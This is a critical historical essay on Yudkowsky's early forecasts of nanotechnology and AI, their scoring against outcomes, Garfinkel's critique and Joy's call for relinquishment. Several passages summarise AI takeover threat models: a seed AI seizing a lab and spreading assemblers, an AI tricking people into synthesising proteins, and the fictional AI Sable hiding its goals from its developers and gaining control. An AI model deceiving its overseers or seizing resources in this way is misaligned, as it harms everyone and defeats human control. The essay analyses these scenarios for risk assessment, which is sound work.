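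The largest AI companies now own the equivalent of more than a million H100s, so they have reached the second row without nanotechnology. Language models support part of the brute-force idea, since they come from fairly simple training methods and a huge amount of computing, and their makers cannot fully explain how they work. But the models also learned from a vast amount of human writing, which played no part in the March message. Because ordinary chips were enough to build these powerful models, this link has lost most of its importance as a reason to fear nanotechnology.

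### One morning in January 2008

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, described how he hoped the Singularity would happen. He sent the message on 18 October 1999, nine months before the Singularity Institute existed. In his story, people donate their computers' spare time to a charity on the eighth of each month, and the institute asks for January 2008. Its press release contains plenty of jargon but never mentions the Singularity. An invented group of opponents, the Terrahuman Foundation, complains as usual, and the press has lost interest. The day then goes as follows, in US Eastern time:

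- At 9 a.m. a seed AI, a program that redesigns itself to become more intelligent, gets past whatever had been holding it back. One screen at the institute shows this, and nobody else knows.
- At 10 a.m. it takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and has it produce an assembler.
- At 11 a.m. the assembler is quietly reproducing throughout the atmosphere.
- At 2 p.m. the Singularity happens everywhere on Earth. "No time to panic," Yudkowsky wrote.

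The message is playful, and its times are not serious estimates. In the *Plan*, written around the same time, he expected the step from laboratory to full nanotechnology to take a couple of days, or a couple of hours at the very least. He also warned that he was not a nanotechnology expert and "could be totally off base". To get from one basement to the far side of the world in a three-hour afternoon, the machines would have to travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The airborne replicators that Freitas described would take about a month to drift that far.

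Bryan Moss, another subscriber, replied to Yudkowsky the same day with a different complaint. In the story, "nothing much" happens from 1999 to 2007, even though in those years somebody has to found the institute, write the software and impress the public enough for it to donate its computers. Moss thought this mundane work mattered most.

Yudkowsky soon changed the first part of the story. By the time of the *Plan*, he had given up the idea of running the AI across the internet, because a public project would attract protest and regulation, and he expected to rent a supercomputer quietly. In January 2001 he wrote that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. A thousand PCs of the time could perform perhaps 10¹² operations a second, a hundred-thousandth of the minimum he had specified ten months earlier. The estimate was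 never very firm, since it could fall that far without a working program to justify the change. Samantha Atkins, also on the list, reasonably asked where the design and the plans for funding and staff were.

The story ends happily, but much of it would alarm anyone who did not trust the AI. People lend their computers for what they are told is a test of an AI, and nobody asks them whether they want a Singularity. Invisible machines fill the air that six billion people breathe, and in the *Plan*'s version they also disable nuclear weapons and put down riots. Yudkowsky hoped for this because he still expected a superintelligence to be good. If its goals were harmful, the same events would kill everyone, and he needed to change little else in the scenario when he later wrote about AI as a danger.

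### The route in the 2008 chapter

Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) describes how an AI running on a computer might gain the ability to build things in the physical world. Proteins are chains that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. The AI first learns to predict how proteins fold. It then designs proteins that assemble themselves into very simple machinery, gets people to make them without knowing what they are for, and uses that machinery to build better machinery. After several rounds, it has full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week once a fast intelligence could solve the folding problem.

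He chose nanotechnology because molecular machines work quickly and atoms are ready-made, perfectly uniform parts. The AI would need what he called rapid infrastructure, meaning any way to change the world on a large scale without waiting for people. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience a week as about 19,000 years, so waiting for human workers would seem very slow to it.

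In the draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) also answered readers who doubted that cleverness could beat physical force. He responded to the saying that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that guns were themselves a product of intelligence. Early humans had no impressive claws or teeth, and other animals would have had no reason to expect that they would one day drive tanks. This is a good reason to expect a much more intelligent mind to find methods that people have not thought of. But humans took many thousands of years to get from spears to tanks, so the comparison gives little support to the estimate of a week.

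### Multiplying the steps

A scenario with several steps can be less likely than it sounds. In a hypothetical plan with five steps, if each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). That chance would be about 59% if each step had a 90% chance, and about 3% if each had a 50% chance.

*For FAI*, a later discussion on LessWrong, suggests that people add nanotechnology to talk of AI to make the future sound more plausible through "burdensome details". Added details can have this effect. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second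 group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Yudkowsky described this experiment in his other chapter in the 2008 book, so he knew that vivid details can distort a reader's judgement.

He answered that the steps were only examples. In the chapter on AI he wrote that he was not clever enough to find the best route, and that an AI that found one route blocked would choose another. If there are three independent routes, each with a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 70%. With ten routes, it is about 98%. On this view, showing that one step is impossible does little to weaken the argument.

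But this calculation assumes that the routes fail independently. If every route includes the same difficult step, and the AI has a 20% chance of completing that step, then its overall chance of success is at most 20%, even if it can think of a thousand routes. The number of routes therefore matters less than whether they all depend on one step that the AI might fail.

The same arithmetic can make disaster look likely. In his reply to Marlow, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's chance of survival was the product of three probabilities: that AI comes before nanotechnology, that Friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to create an AI succeeds in making it friendly. If these were 50%, 80% and 50% (invented figures again), the chance of survival would be 20%. He assumed that safety required several steps to succeed and that destruction would follow if any of them failed, while his critics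 did the reverse. Anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing the conditions it requires, so the result depends heavily on which outcome the writer takes as the default.

A scenario can be useful without a probability. It can identify the abilities an AI would need and the places where people might stop it, and it can rebut the claim that a program could never affect the physical world. But it shows that a disaster is possible only if every step in it is possible, and the evidence for the steps in the 2008 chapter is uneven. Living cells prove that protein machines can copy themselves, but there is no comparable proof that such machines can build Drexler's assemblers, or build them in a week. According to the 2006 draft, people should be more worried because AI has no accident statistics of the kind that exist for asteroids. The lack of statistics may be a good reason for caution,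 but it leaves the probability of these scenarios unknown.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The main technical objection is that developing any new physical technology requires laboratory work. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* accepts that a very intelligent AI could learn from much less data than people need, but denies that it could learn from none. Nobody knows enough about how artificial nanomachines would behave to design them without testing. The AI would have to run experiments, see how the parts interact with one another and their surroundings, and try again.

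A project might take people ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experimental results. An AI that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in less than three minutes, but the project would still take five years. Yudkowsky's extreme speeds therefore help much less than they seem to. To finish in a week, the AI would also have to cut the time spent on experiments about 260-fold.

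Greater intelligence might considerably shorten the time an AI needed for experiments. A better scientist chooses more informative experiments, runs many at once and learns more from published results. Molecular machines also move quickly, so tests might go much faster once the AI had a first generation of machines to run them. Progress would be slowest at the beginning, when the AI depended on ordinary laboratories and the people in them. People would also have the best chance to notice and stop the AI during this period.

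Some critics also argue that the calculations themselves are too hard. *For FAI* compares building with individual atoms to making Lego models by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. The equation that describes how atoms interact becomes extremely difficult to solve as the number of particles grows, and a superintelligence would face the same equation. It might avoid solving the equation exactly, as engineers do when they choose bridge designs whose behaviour they can predict without calculating the motion of every atom. It is still unknown whether any designs for molecular machines are this predictable, and whether anyone could find them without years of testing.

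### What happened with proteins

Computers can now predict how most proteins fold, which was the first step in the 2008 chapter's scenario. In a 2020 international test of protein-structure prediction, many of the predictions made by AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who had designed entirely new proteins by computer.

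AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures was evidence against those who had thought the problem too hard. They had usually imagined a computer that simulated every atom, whereas AlphaFold learned patterns from examples. It also needed nothing close to a superintelligence. AlphaFold saved many experiments, but it relied on about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over roughly half a century. No similar collection exists for artificial molecular machines, since nobody has built enough of them, and protein designers still have to make and test their designs, many of which fail.

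AlphaFold's success did not lead to nanotechnology within a week, but this does not refute the chapter. Yudkowsky counted the week from when a fast, general intelligence could solve the folding problem, whereas AlphaFold cannot make plans or deceive a laboratory. Its success removes one doubt about the route to nanotechnology, but the later steps remain as uncertain as before.

The speed of those later steps matters because a slow route gives people time to react. The economist Robin Hanson also doubted that one AI project could get far ahead of everybody else. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he expected many competing groups to share and copy improvements, as firms do now, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself so fast that nobody else would matter. If experiments take years, Hanson's scenario is more likely, because rivals would have time to catch up and might use their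 own AIs to watch for trouble.

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, complains that almost nobody tries to work out how long any of this would take. It suggests choosing a technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimating the time or resources they would need to develop it. The AIs need not be superintelligent for the exercise to be useful. If a billion AIs with the skills of top human scientists could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years, more intelligent ones could too. If they could not, people would learn which obstacle had stopped them and could ask whether more intelligence would remove it.

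Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on nanotechnology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which hides its intentions from the company that trained it, obtains money, and gets people to work for it, some of them unknowingly. It releases an engineered disease, and the survivors come to depend on AI to treat it and keep the economy going. Advanced molecular technology appears late in the story, after Sable has gained control by more ordinary means. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one example of how people could lose, and expect a real superintelligence to do something nobody has imagined. Yudkowsky has often compared this to playing a much stronger chess program, which you can expect to win even though you can't predict its moves.

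Someone who thinks assemblers are impossible could therefore still find much of Sable's story believable, but not the morning in 1999 or the week in 2008. The comparison with chess is less convincing. People are confident that a chess program will win because they have seen such programs win thousands of games, under rules that never change and with every piece in view. Sable's route is also much slower than Yudkowsky's earlier ones. It depends for a long time on human helpers, any of whom might realise what is going on.

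## Forecasts, surveys and how they turned out

The case for hurrying to build AI depended on when AI and nanotechnology would arrive. There was no need to rush if AI was due first anyway, or if both were a century away and people had plenty of time to think. Several people in and around the movement wrote down dates or probabilities, and some of them can now be checked.

Yudkowsky gave the fullest list, in an appendix to the *Plan*. He dated each technology by a measure he called "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS), the year it would arrive if research continued at its current pace and none of the other listed technologies arrived first. He therefore estimated the date for AI assuming no nanocomputers, and the date for uploading assuming no molecular nanotechnology.

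| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2012, later moved to 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to think more rationally | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that raise intelligence by joining brain and computer | 2020 |
| First useful work by people whose brains were altered in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading everywhere | 2060 |

Yudkowsky gave a range of dates only for nanotechnology. He thought there was a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015. He started from experts' guesses, including Drexler's prediction of 2015, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, and adjusted them for later progress. He then moved the 50% point from 2012 to 2010, or perhaps earlier, because of reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He called the other dates his best guesses and did not explain where they came from.

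### How the dates became a deadline

On these figures, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI, and Yudkowsky expected a war soon after nanotechnology arrived. He therefore thought someone had to finish an AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, which meant doing 20 years of work in five to ten years, counting from 2000. He thought this was possible because AI research was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. Some transhumanists preferred uploading because they trusted minds that had once been human, but he ruled it out because it would have needed 40 years of work in ten, in a field that was much harder to speed up.

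He did not present 2010 as the likeliest date for AI. The *Plan* was supposed to change the future, and he used forecasts to choose between actions. In principle, the value of an action is the probability of each future that might follow from it, multiplied by how good that future is, and added up:

V(action) = Σ P(future | action) × V(future)

In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. Another lowers these chances to 20% and 45%. If the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar −N and everything else 0, the first action has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.3N and the second 0.45 − 0.2N. The second is therefore better if nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. Yudkowsky never did such sums. He thought rough magnitudes were enough, and that if a small change in the assumptions reversed the advice, people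 should decide some other way.

The deadline does worse by that rule than he thought. He gave no range for AI, but suppose its date was as uncertain as nanotechnology's, about nine years either way, and both followed a bell curve. With middle dates of 2010 for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI, AI would come first only about 6% of the time. If both dates were uncertain by 27 years either way, it would come first about 30% of the time. His confidence about the order therefore depended on being able to date two unprecedented inventions to within about a decade.

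The Singularity Institute soon published dates for its own AI. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces them from the institute's October 2000 website. The institute estimated that its AI would exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. It hoped to beat the CRNS date by about a decade because Yudkowsky now believed he understood self-improving AI well enough for a small private team to build it, without the new industry that the *Plan* had called for.

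### What the 30% meant

In March 1999, when he was 19, Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". His words survive in a reply of 25 March from a subscriber called den Otter, message 3561 in the Extropians' archive for that quarter. Yudkowsky thought the most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, and that nanowar would come before 2015. At the earliest, his own AI project, Elisson, might succeed in 2006, and nanowar might begin in 2003.

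Later accounts turn the 30% into 70% and differ on what it measures. In the satirical post, it is a chance of at least 70% that nanotechnology would cause human extinction. According to the page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, in an online archive of failed predictions about AI, he gave a greater than 70% chance that molecular nanotechnology would be developed between 2003 and 2015. The page cites Ben Garfinkel's article *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), but the sentence it puts in quotation marks is not in that article.

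In the 1999 message, the 30% is humanity's chance of survival, and 2003 and 2015 appear in separate sentences about when a war might start. Yudkowsky gave no probability there for the arrival of nanotechnology. He later gave one in the *Plan*, 65% for 2007 to 2015, which is close enough to 70% that somebody may have mixed up the two documents. The first reading is nearly right, but Yudkowsky did not attribute the whole 70% to nanotechnology.

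It is less clear whether the 30% covers what happens after a superintelligence arrives. Just before giving the figure, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would create some kind of Singularity if it survived, and that a longer wait gave it more chances to wipe itself out. "Making it" therefore seems to mean lasting until the Singularity. But in the same discussion he called the treatment people could expect from superintelligences "a fifty-fifty coinflip". If the 30% excludes that risk, as the surrounding sentences suggest, the chance of a good outcome was at most 15%. If the 30% includes it, humanity had up to a 60% chance of reaching the Singularity.

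Two other figures are easy to confuse with these. A year later, in another argument with den Otter, Yudkowsky called 70% a reasonable upper limit on "our chance of success", which is almost the reverse of a 70% chance of extinction. The 30% chance of nanowar in the *Plan* is only an example of how to do the arithmetic.

Yudkowsky did not show how he got the 30%, and other subscribers who knew his reasons disagreed with it. Den Otter called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and thought Yudkowsky worried too much about it and too little about superintelligence. Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving even if nobody built an AI early. He also saw little danger in superintelligence, since he could not imagine it caring about something as ordinary as its supply of atoms. Yudkowsky replied to den Otter that the case for hurrying held almost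 regardless of how likely a superintelligence was to be kind. That follows if the chance of war was as high as Yudkowsky believed, and his only estimate of that chance was the 30%.

### Bostrom's estimate and the 2008 survey

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion. The estimate has no end date and covers permanent stagnation as well as extinction, so it isn't directly comparable to Yudkowsky's figure, which was about survival over the next couple of decades.

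Some of Bostrom's reasons were indirect. He argued that people should take little comfort from humanity's survival so far, because even if life on nearly every Earth-like planet died out before intelligence evolved, any intelligent observers would still find themselves on one of the exceptions. He also suspected that stories distort people's sense of what is plausible. Films show heroes fighting off invaders but hardly ever show everyone dying suddenly and without warning, because that would be dull to watch. Both points are reasons to distrust a feeling of safety, but they don't give a reason to choose 25% over 5% or 60%.

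Bostrom added that even a probability of about 1% would deserve serious attention, because so much was at stake. The satirical post takes this reasoning to an extreme. It starts from an estimate that 10⁵² people might live in the future and supposes that a rushed AI project has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them. That works out to a trillion lives saved on average, so by this reasoning, at $3,000 a life, donors should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on the project. The author then asks for some of the money. The post shows why high stakes cannot make up for an invented probability, but it does not refute Bostrom, whose 1% is enormously larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

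In July 2008 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey in which participants gave their best guesses at the chance of different kinds of disaster before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
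|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. The Extropians had also ranked weapons above accidents. The participants expected AI disasters to be unusually likely to end in extinction. Their median probability was the same for AI killing a billion people as for AI killing everyone, which suggests they thought an AI able to do the first would probably do the second. Their overall estimate of a 19% risk of extinction by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.23% a year.

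The answers seem somewhat inconsistent. The median estimate of extinction risk is higher for nanotechnology weapons than for all wars combined, although such weapons would presumably be used mostly in wars. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since terrorists might use them too, but it suggests that people answered each question separately and by feel.

A bigger problem is that the sample was probably skewed. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes are likely to be more worried than other experts, and those who fill in a survey there may be more worried still. Many of them had also read the same few authors. The conference opened with the launch of the book that contained Yudkowsky's two chapters, and he gave a lecture the next day. Sandberg had argued about nanowar on the Extropians' list. The survey therefore shows that the fear had spread to some academics by 2008, but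 it isn't independent evidence that the fear was justified.

Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, and warned that some of them might have meant zero. Counting those as zeros could lower the median a lot. For example, if three people answer 1%, 5% and 10%, the median is 5%. If two more left the question blank because they thought the disaster impossible, the true median is 1%.

### How the forecasts have done

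The forecasts for nanotechnology were wrong. Nobody had built an assembler by 2020, and nobody has built one since. The CRNS date assumed that no other technology on the list would interfere, and none did, so that assumption doesn't excuse the miss. Yudkowsky had given what happened a chance of at most 5%. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 95% forecast of nanotechnology by 2020 scores 0.90, compared with 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

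A single miss of this kind proves little, since even a perfect forecaster will see something with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. But he made his forecast worse by moving the date earlier in response to news. In the *Plan*, he wrote that the real deadline was looking more like 2005, though he allowed that progress might be slower and said he would be overjoyed to have until 2020. Drexler, who knew the subject far better, also expected nanotechnology too early.

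The 30% is harder to score. Humanity got past 2015, but something with a 30% chance happens fairly often, and nobody would have been left to record the other result. The missing weapons are better evidence, because Yudkowsky expected people to die in a war fought with machines that nobody has managed to build. Humanity therefore did not survive by beating the odds he described. Bostrom's figure and the survey cannot be scored yet. If the 25% applied to a single century and the risk was the same every year, the chance of surviving the first 24 years was about 93%, and on the survey's 19%, the chance of surviving from 2008 to 2026 was about 96%.

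Yudkowsky's date of 2020 was too early for AI, though by much less. The best-known language model of that year, GPT-3, could write fluent paragraphs but could not carry out a research project, let alone redesign itself. The institute's range also ended in 2020, and the institute never built the AI it had promised.

By October 2026, AI systems were doing part of the work that he had expected a self-improving AI to do alone. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic stated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and set a target of an automated AI researcher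 by March 2028. Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

So the forecast for AI was at least six years too early, and nobody knows how many more. In July 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. That would make Yudkowsky about 12 years early, which would be quite respectable for a forecast made 20 years ahead. The median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, using a demanding definition, expected one in 2050, if it comes this century at all. That would make him about 30 years early, too large an error to be respectable.

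The order in which AI and nanotechnology arrive matters more than either date. If both had been 15 years late, the argument for hurrying AI would still have held, only with later dates. But AI has advanced a long way while Drexler's assemblers have hardly advanced at all, so people never had to choose between a rushed AI and a nanotechnological war. The other forecasts in the table have done little better. Brain implants now let some paralysed people control computers, but they do not make anyone more intelligent, and nobody is known to have re-engineered an adult to be more rational. The dates for uploading are still in the future.

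### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, responded by examining Yudkowsky's record. He argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He thought Yudkowsky had fairly clearly been wrong to predict that nanotechnology would soon wipe out humanity, and to believe that a small team could build a superhuman AI by about 2010.

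On nanotechnology, he quoted an essay that Yudkowsky had last revised in 1999. In it, Yudkowsky vaguely recalled a graph of the smallest amount of material that people could manipulate. Extended forward, it reached single atoms in about 2035. Yudkowsky dismissed this projection because scientists had already moved single atoms with a scanning microscope, and he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". The projection has held up better than his guess.

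Garfinkel's other examples are weaker evidence than a forecast whose date has passed, because they depend on questions that people in the field still dispute. He thought Yudkowsky had been too sure in the 2008 debate with Hanson that a few people with good ideas and modest computers could suddenly produce a superintelligence, when recent progress had needed huge amounts of data and computing power. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive when they still had large gaps.

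Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had been very young at the time, and one compared this to digging up someone's silly high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few teenagers decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working to prevent it. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the new one. His reply is convincing about the nanotechnology forecast, which Yudkowsky believed for years and acted on, but less so about the AI dates, which the institute itself had called a guess.

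Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. A commenter answered that disowning an opinion doesn't remove a bad prediction from someone's record. The issue is whether he learned from it, and Garfinkel could find no account of what the failed forecasts had taught him. Yudkowsky had written at length about his early mistakes, but mainly to explain why he took so long to worry about AI.

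He had mentioned the forecasts at least once, in a dialogue published in 2021. He quoted his own dates from March 1999, attributed them to "a certain teenaged futurist", and had another character complain that they came without probabilities. He replied that almost nobody attached probability distributions to forecasts in 1999. That may be true of other people, but it is a poor defence of him, because he gave a probability distribution for nanotechnology in the *Plan*, begun the same year. That distribution was far too narrow, but he already believed that beliefs should be expressed in "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", as he wrote in the same document.

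The most serious objection was that Garfinkel had chosen only failures, and he admitted in the article that his examples were "cherry-picked". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that people who make no bold claims have no failures to list, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who does original work. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought he had been broadly right, because many researchers had since moved towards his views on AI. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. Someone deciding whether to work on AI or on pandemics needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%, and the person who first noticed the risk may not be the best judge of its size.

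After the discussion, Garfinkel publicly accepted that his main claim, about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's estimates, was "importantly under-supported", because he had shown some failures without weighing them against Yudkowsky's experience and originality. Years earlier, he had read many old papers and mailing-list posts and formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He explained that he had used the examples that came to mind first. He then realised that they might well be a biased sample and dropped the claim that they were typical, but he still thought they showed a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

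The two clear failures support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than two independent failures would be. The same person made both forecasts within about two years, and he set out to build an AI by 2010 because he expected nanotechnology by then. The failures help show how far to trust his probabilities, but they don't weaken his arguments about the goals of a superintelligence. Garfinkel took those arguments seriously. He put the chance of an existential disaster this century from AI with the wrong goals at a few per cent, and called even that extremely high.

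## What the fear led them to propose

Yudkowsky based his deadline on forecasts, but he thought the choice between superweapons and superintelligence was unavoidable whatever the dates. Someone would eventually build one or the other, he argued, so superintelligence should come first.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody could postpone both. If humanity lasted another thousand years, he wrote, somebody would experiment on brains or build an AI, whatever safeguards were in place, and in a million years evolution would produce a superintelligence unaided. He also cited the lack of any sign of aliens. If a species could stay at a human level of intelligence indefinitely, some older one should have done so and spread everywhere, including to Earth.

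This shows at most that humanity cannot stay as it is forever, but a plan to finish an AI by 2010 depends on the claim that humanity cannot wait 50 years. The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is also poor evidence for his side, since superintelligences should have spread through space too. He admitted that he could think of no future for an intelligent species that would explain it.

He gave a more practical reason in his 2008 chapter on AI, where he sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy works if one group does its job, a majoritarian strategy needs most people to go along with it, and a unanimous one fails if anybody refuses. Speeding up a technology is usually local, slowing one down is majoritarian, and giving one up is unanimous. A dozen programmers could at least try to build an AI, but they could not stop every laboratory in the world from working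 on nanotechnology. This explains why a small group would prefer to build something, but it doesn't show whether building is safer.

The *Plan* illustrates the tradeoff such a group faces with an example of two actions. One has a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity and a 30% chance of leading to nanowar. The more cautious one lowers those chances to 45% and 20%. If all other outcomes count as zero, the cautious action is better when nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good.

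The other outcomes probably shouldn't count as zero, though. In them humanity has neither destroyed itself nor built a superintelligence, so it can try again. They make up 20% of cases under the riskier action and 35% under the more cautious one. Let the Singularity be worth 1, nanowar −N, and another try v. The cautious action is then better if

N > 0.5 − 1.5v

If another try is worth more than a third as much as the Singularity, the cautious action is the better choice no matter how mild nanowar would be. The value of delay therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time. Yudkowsky thought they would do very little with it and would face the same two options again with much the same odds.

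### The plan and its fallbacks

Yudkowsky proposed that volunteers first write a free AI program that helped companies build and repair their own programs. Companies were spending so much on computing that he expected an industry to grow up around the program. A small team could then use the industry's advances to build the seed AI. He guessed that the institute would need about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

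He expected opposition, and thought it would be safest if politicians did not interfere and television ignored the subject. He doubted this would last. If a government restricted the work, he wanted the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China, with copies of everything stored abroad in advance. If several governments did so, he thought the programmers could go underground and exchange encrypted code under false names. He hoped legislators would give up on a ban if it would only send the project overseas, but didn't think this very likely.

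He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive first:

- Survival stations. Some people would live in space, out of the line of fire, in settlements that could support them indefinitely and let their numbers grow. He put the survival of the species ahead of the survival of any individual, himself included, because any survivors would build an AI eventually.
- A seed AI designed in advance. Programmers would write it before any computer could run it, and start it as soon as somebody built a nanocomputer. He considered this the most effective preparation of all.
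- Emergency changes to the brain. Doctors would attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons, in the hope of producing someone clever enough to write the AI or deal with the crisis.
- An "Australian Backup Initiative". If fear of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, records of AI research stored in a safe place would help the survivors to win the race the next time.

Some of these plans fail on his own assumptions. He wanted the stations to exist before military nanotechnology did, but his timetable put replicating weapons three months ahead of spaceships. The stations would have come too late unless people built them with ordinary rockets. He noticed that weapons would probably come before the brain devices too, because the devices would have to work safely inside a living body, while weapons only have to work in the open air. A seed AI held until a nanocomputer could run it would be ready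 on time, but nobody could have tested it before it was needed.

### Why he opposed bans

Yudkowsky refused to try to stop nanotechnology, although that was the obvious response to the fear that it would destroy the world. He made this refusal one of his descriptive principles, the Principle of Nonsuppression, and gave four reasons for it.

One argument for a truce was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some transhumanists thought nanotechnology would save the world and AI would destroy it, while others thought the reverse. If each side sabotaged the other, both would lose and leave the future to people who had thought less about it. The argument works as long as neither side is very sure of itself, because someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone gains nothing from a truce that lets it be built.

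He also thought bans would fail in practice because they would leave the work to rogue states or terrorists, which he compared to leaving the atomic bomb to Hitler or Stalin. But he favoured stopping the spread of dangerous technologies that already existed, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. That distinction makes the principle consistent with his remark in September 1999 that Zyvex, if it succeeded, should conquer the world to keep nanotechnology from everybody else. The example of Hitler is weaker than it looks because Germany never came close to building a bomb, although the scientists who feared a German bomb could not have known that.

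His third reason was that fear of one technology would spread to others, which he compared to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. He argued that anyone who persuaded Congress to pass a Nanotechnology Safety Act would soon get a Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill that covered AI as well. That gives AI researchers a reason to dislike regulation, but someone who thought AI was dangerous too would see the wider coverage as an advantage.

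His last reason for not suppressing technologies was ethical. People are often wrong about what their actions will achieve, and he did not trust himself to know better than the researchers he would be stopping. For all he knew, AI would need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. The same humility seems to count against secretly starting a superintelligence on behalf of six billion people, but he did not apply it there.

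### Joy's proposal and the replies

Bill Joy proposed the opposite in *Wired* in April 2000. He had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. His worries began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that intelligent robots would arrive soon.

In Kurzweil's next book, Joy found a passage about people who hand more and more decisions to machines, because the machines decide better, until they cannot switch the machines off without ruining themselves. He was disturbed to find the argument partly convincing, and then to learn that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew another argument from the joining of North and South America, after which northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand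 years. He thought robots in a free market would do the same to people by bidding up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

Joy concluded that people should give up research on the most dangerous uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and called this relinquishment. He wanted to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, because these technologies might need little else. He cited the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States had renounced in 1969 and most countries had later banned by treaty.

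Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had known Drexler for about 20 years, replied within weeks with *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000), which reprinted the essay with his comments between the paragraphs. He had felt the same alarm in the 1980s, when *Engines of Creation* left him depressed for months. He recovered partly because grey goo turned out to be harder to design than he had feared. The mathematician John von Neumann had described a self-replicating machine half a century earlier, and still nobody had built one. A designer who succeeded could also make harmful mutations practically impossible. He also argued that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build superior robots could use that understanding to improve people. He expected humanity to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

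His point about mutation applies only to accidents. Joy was at least as worried about people who would do harm on purpose, and a careful design would not stop them.

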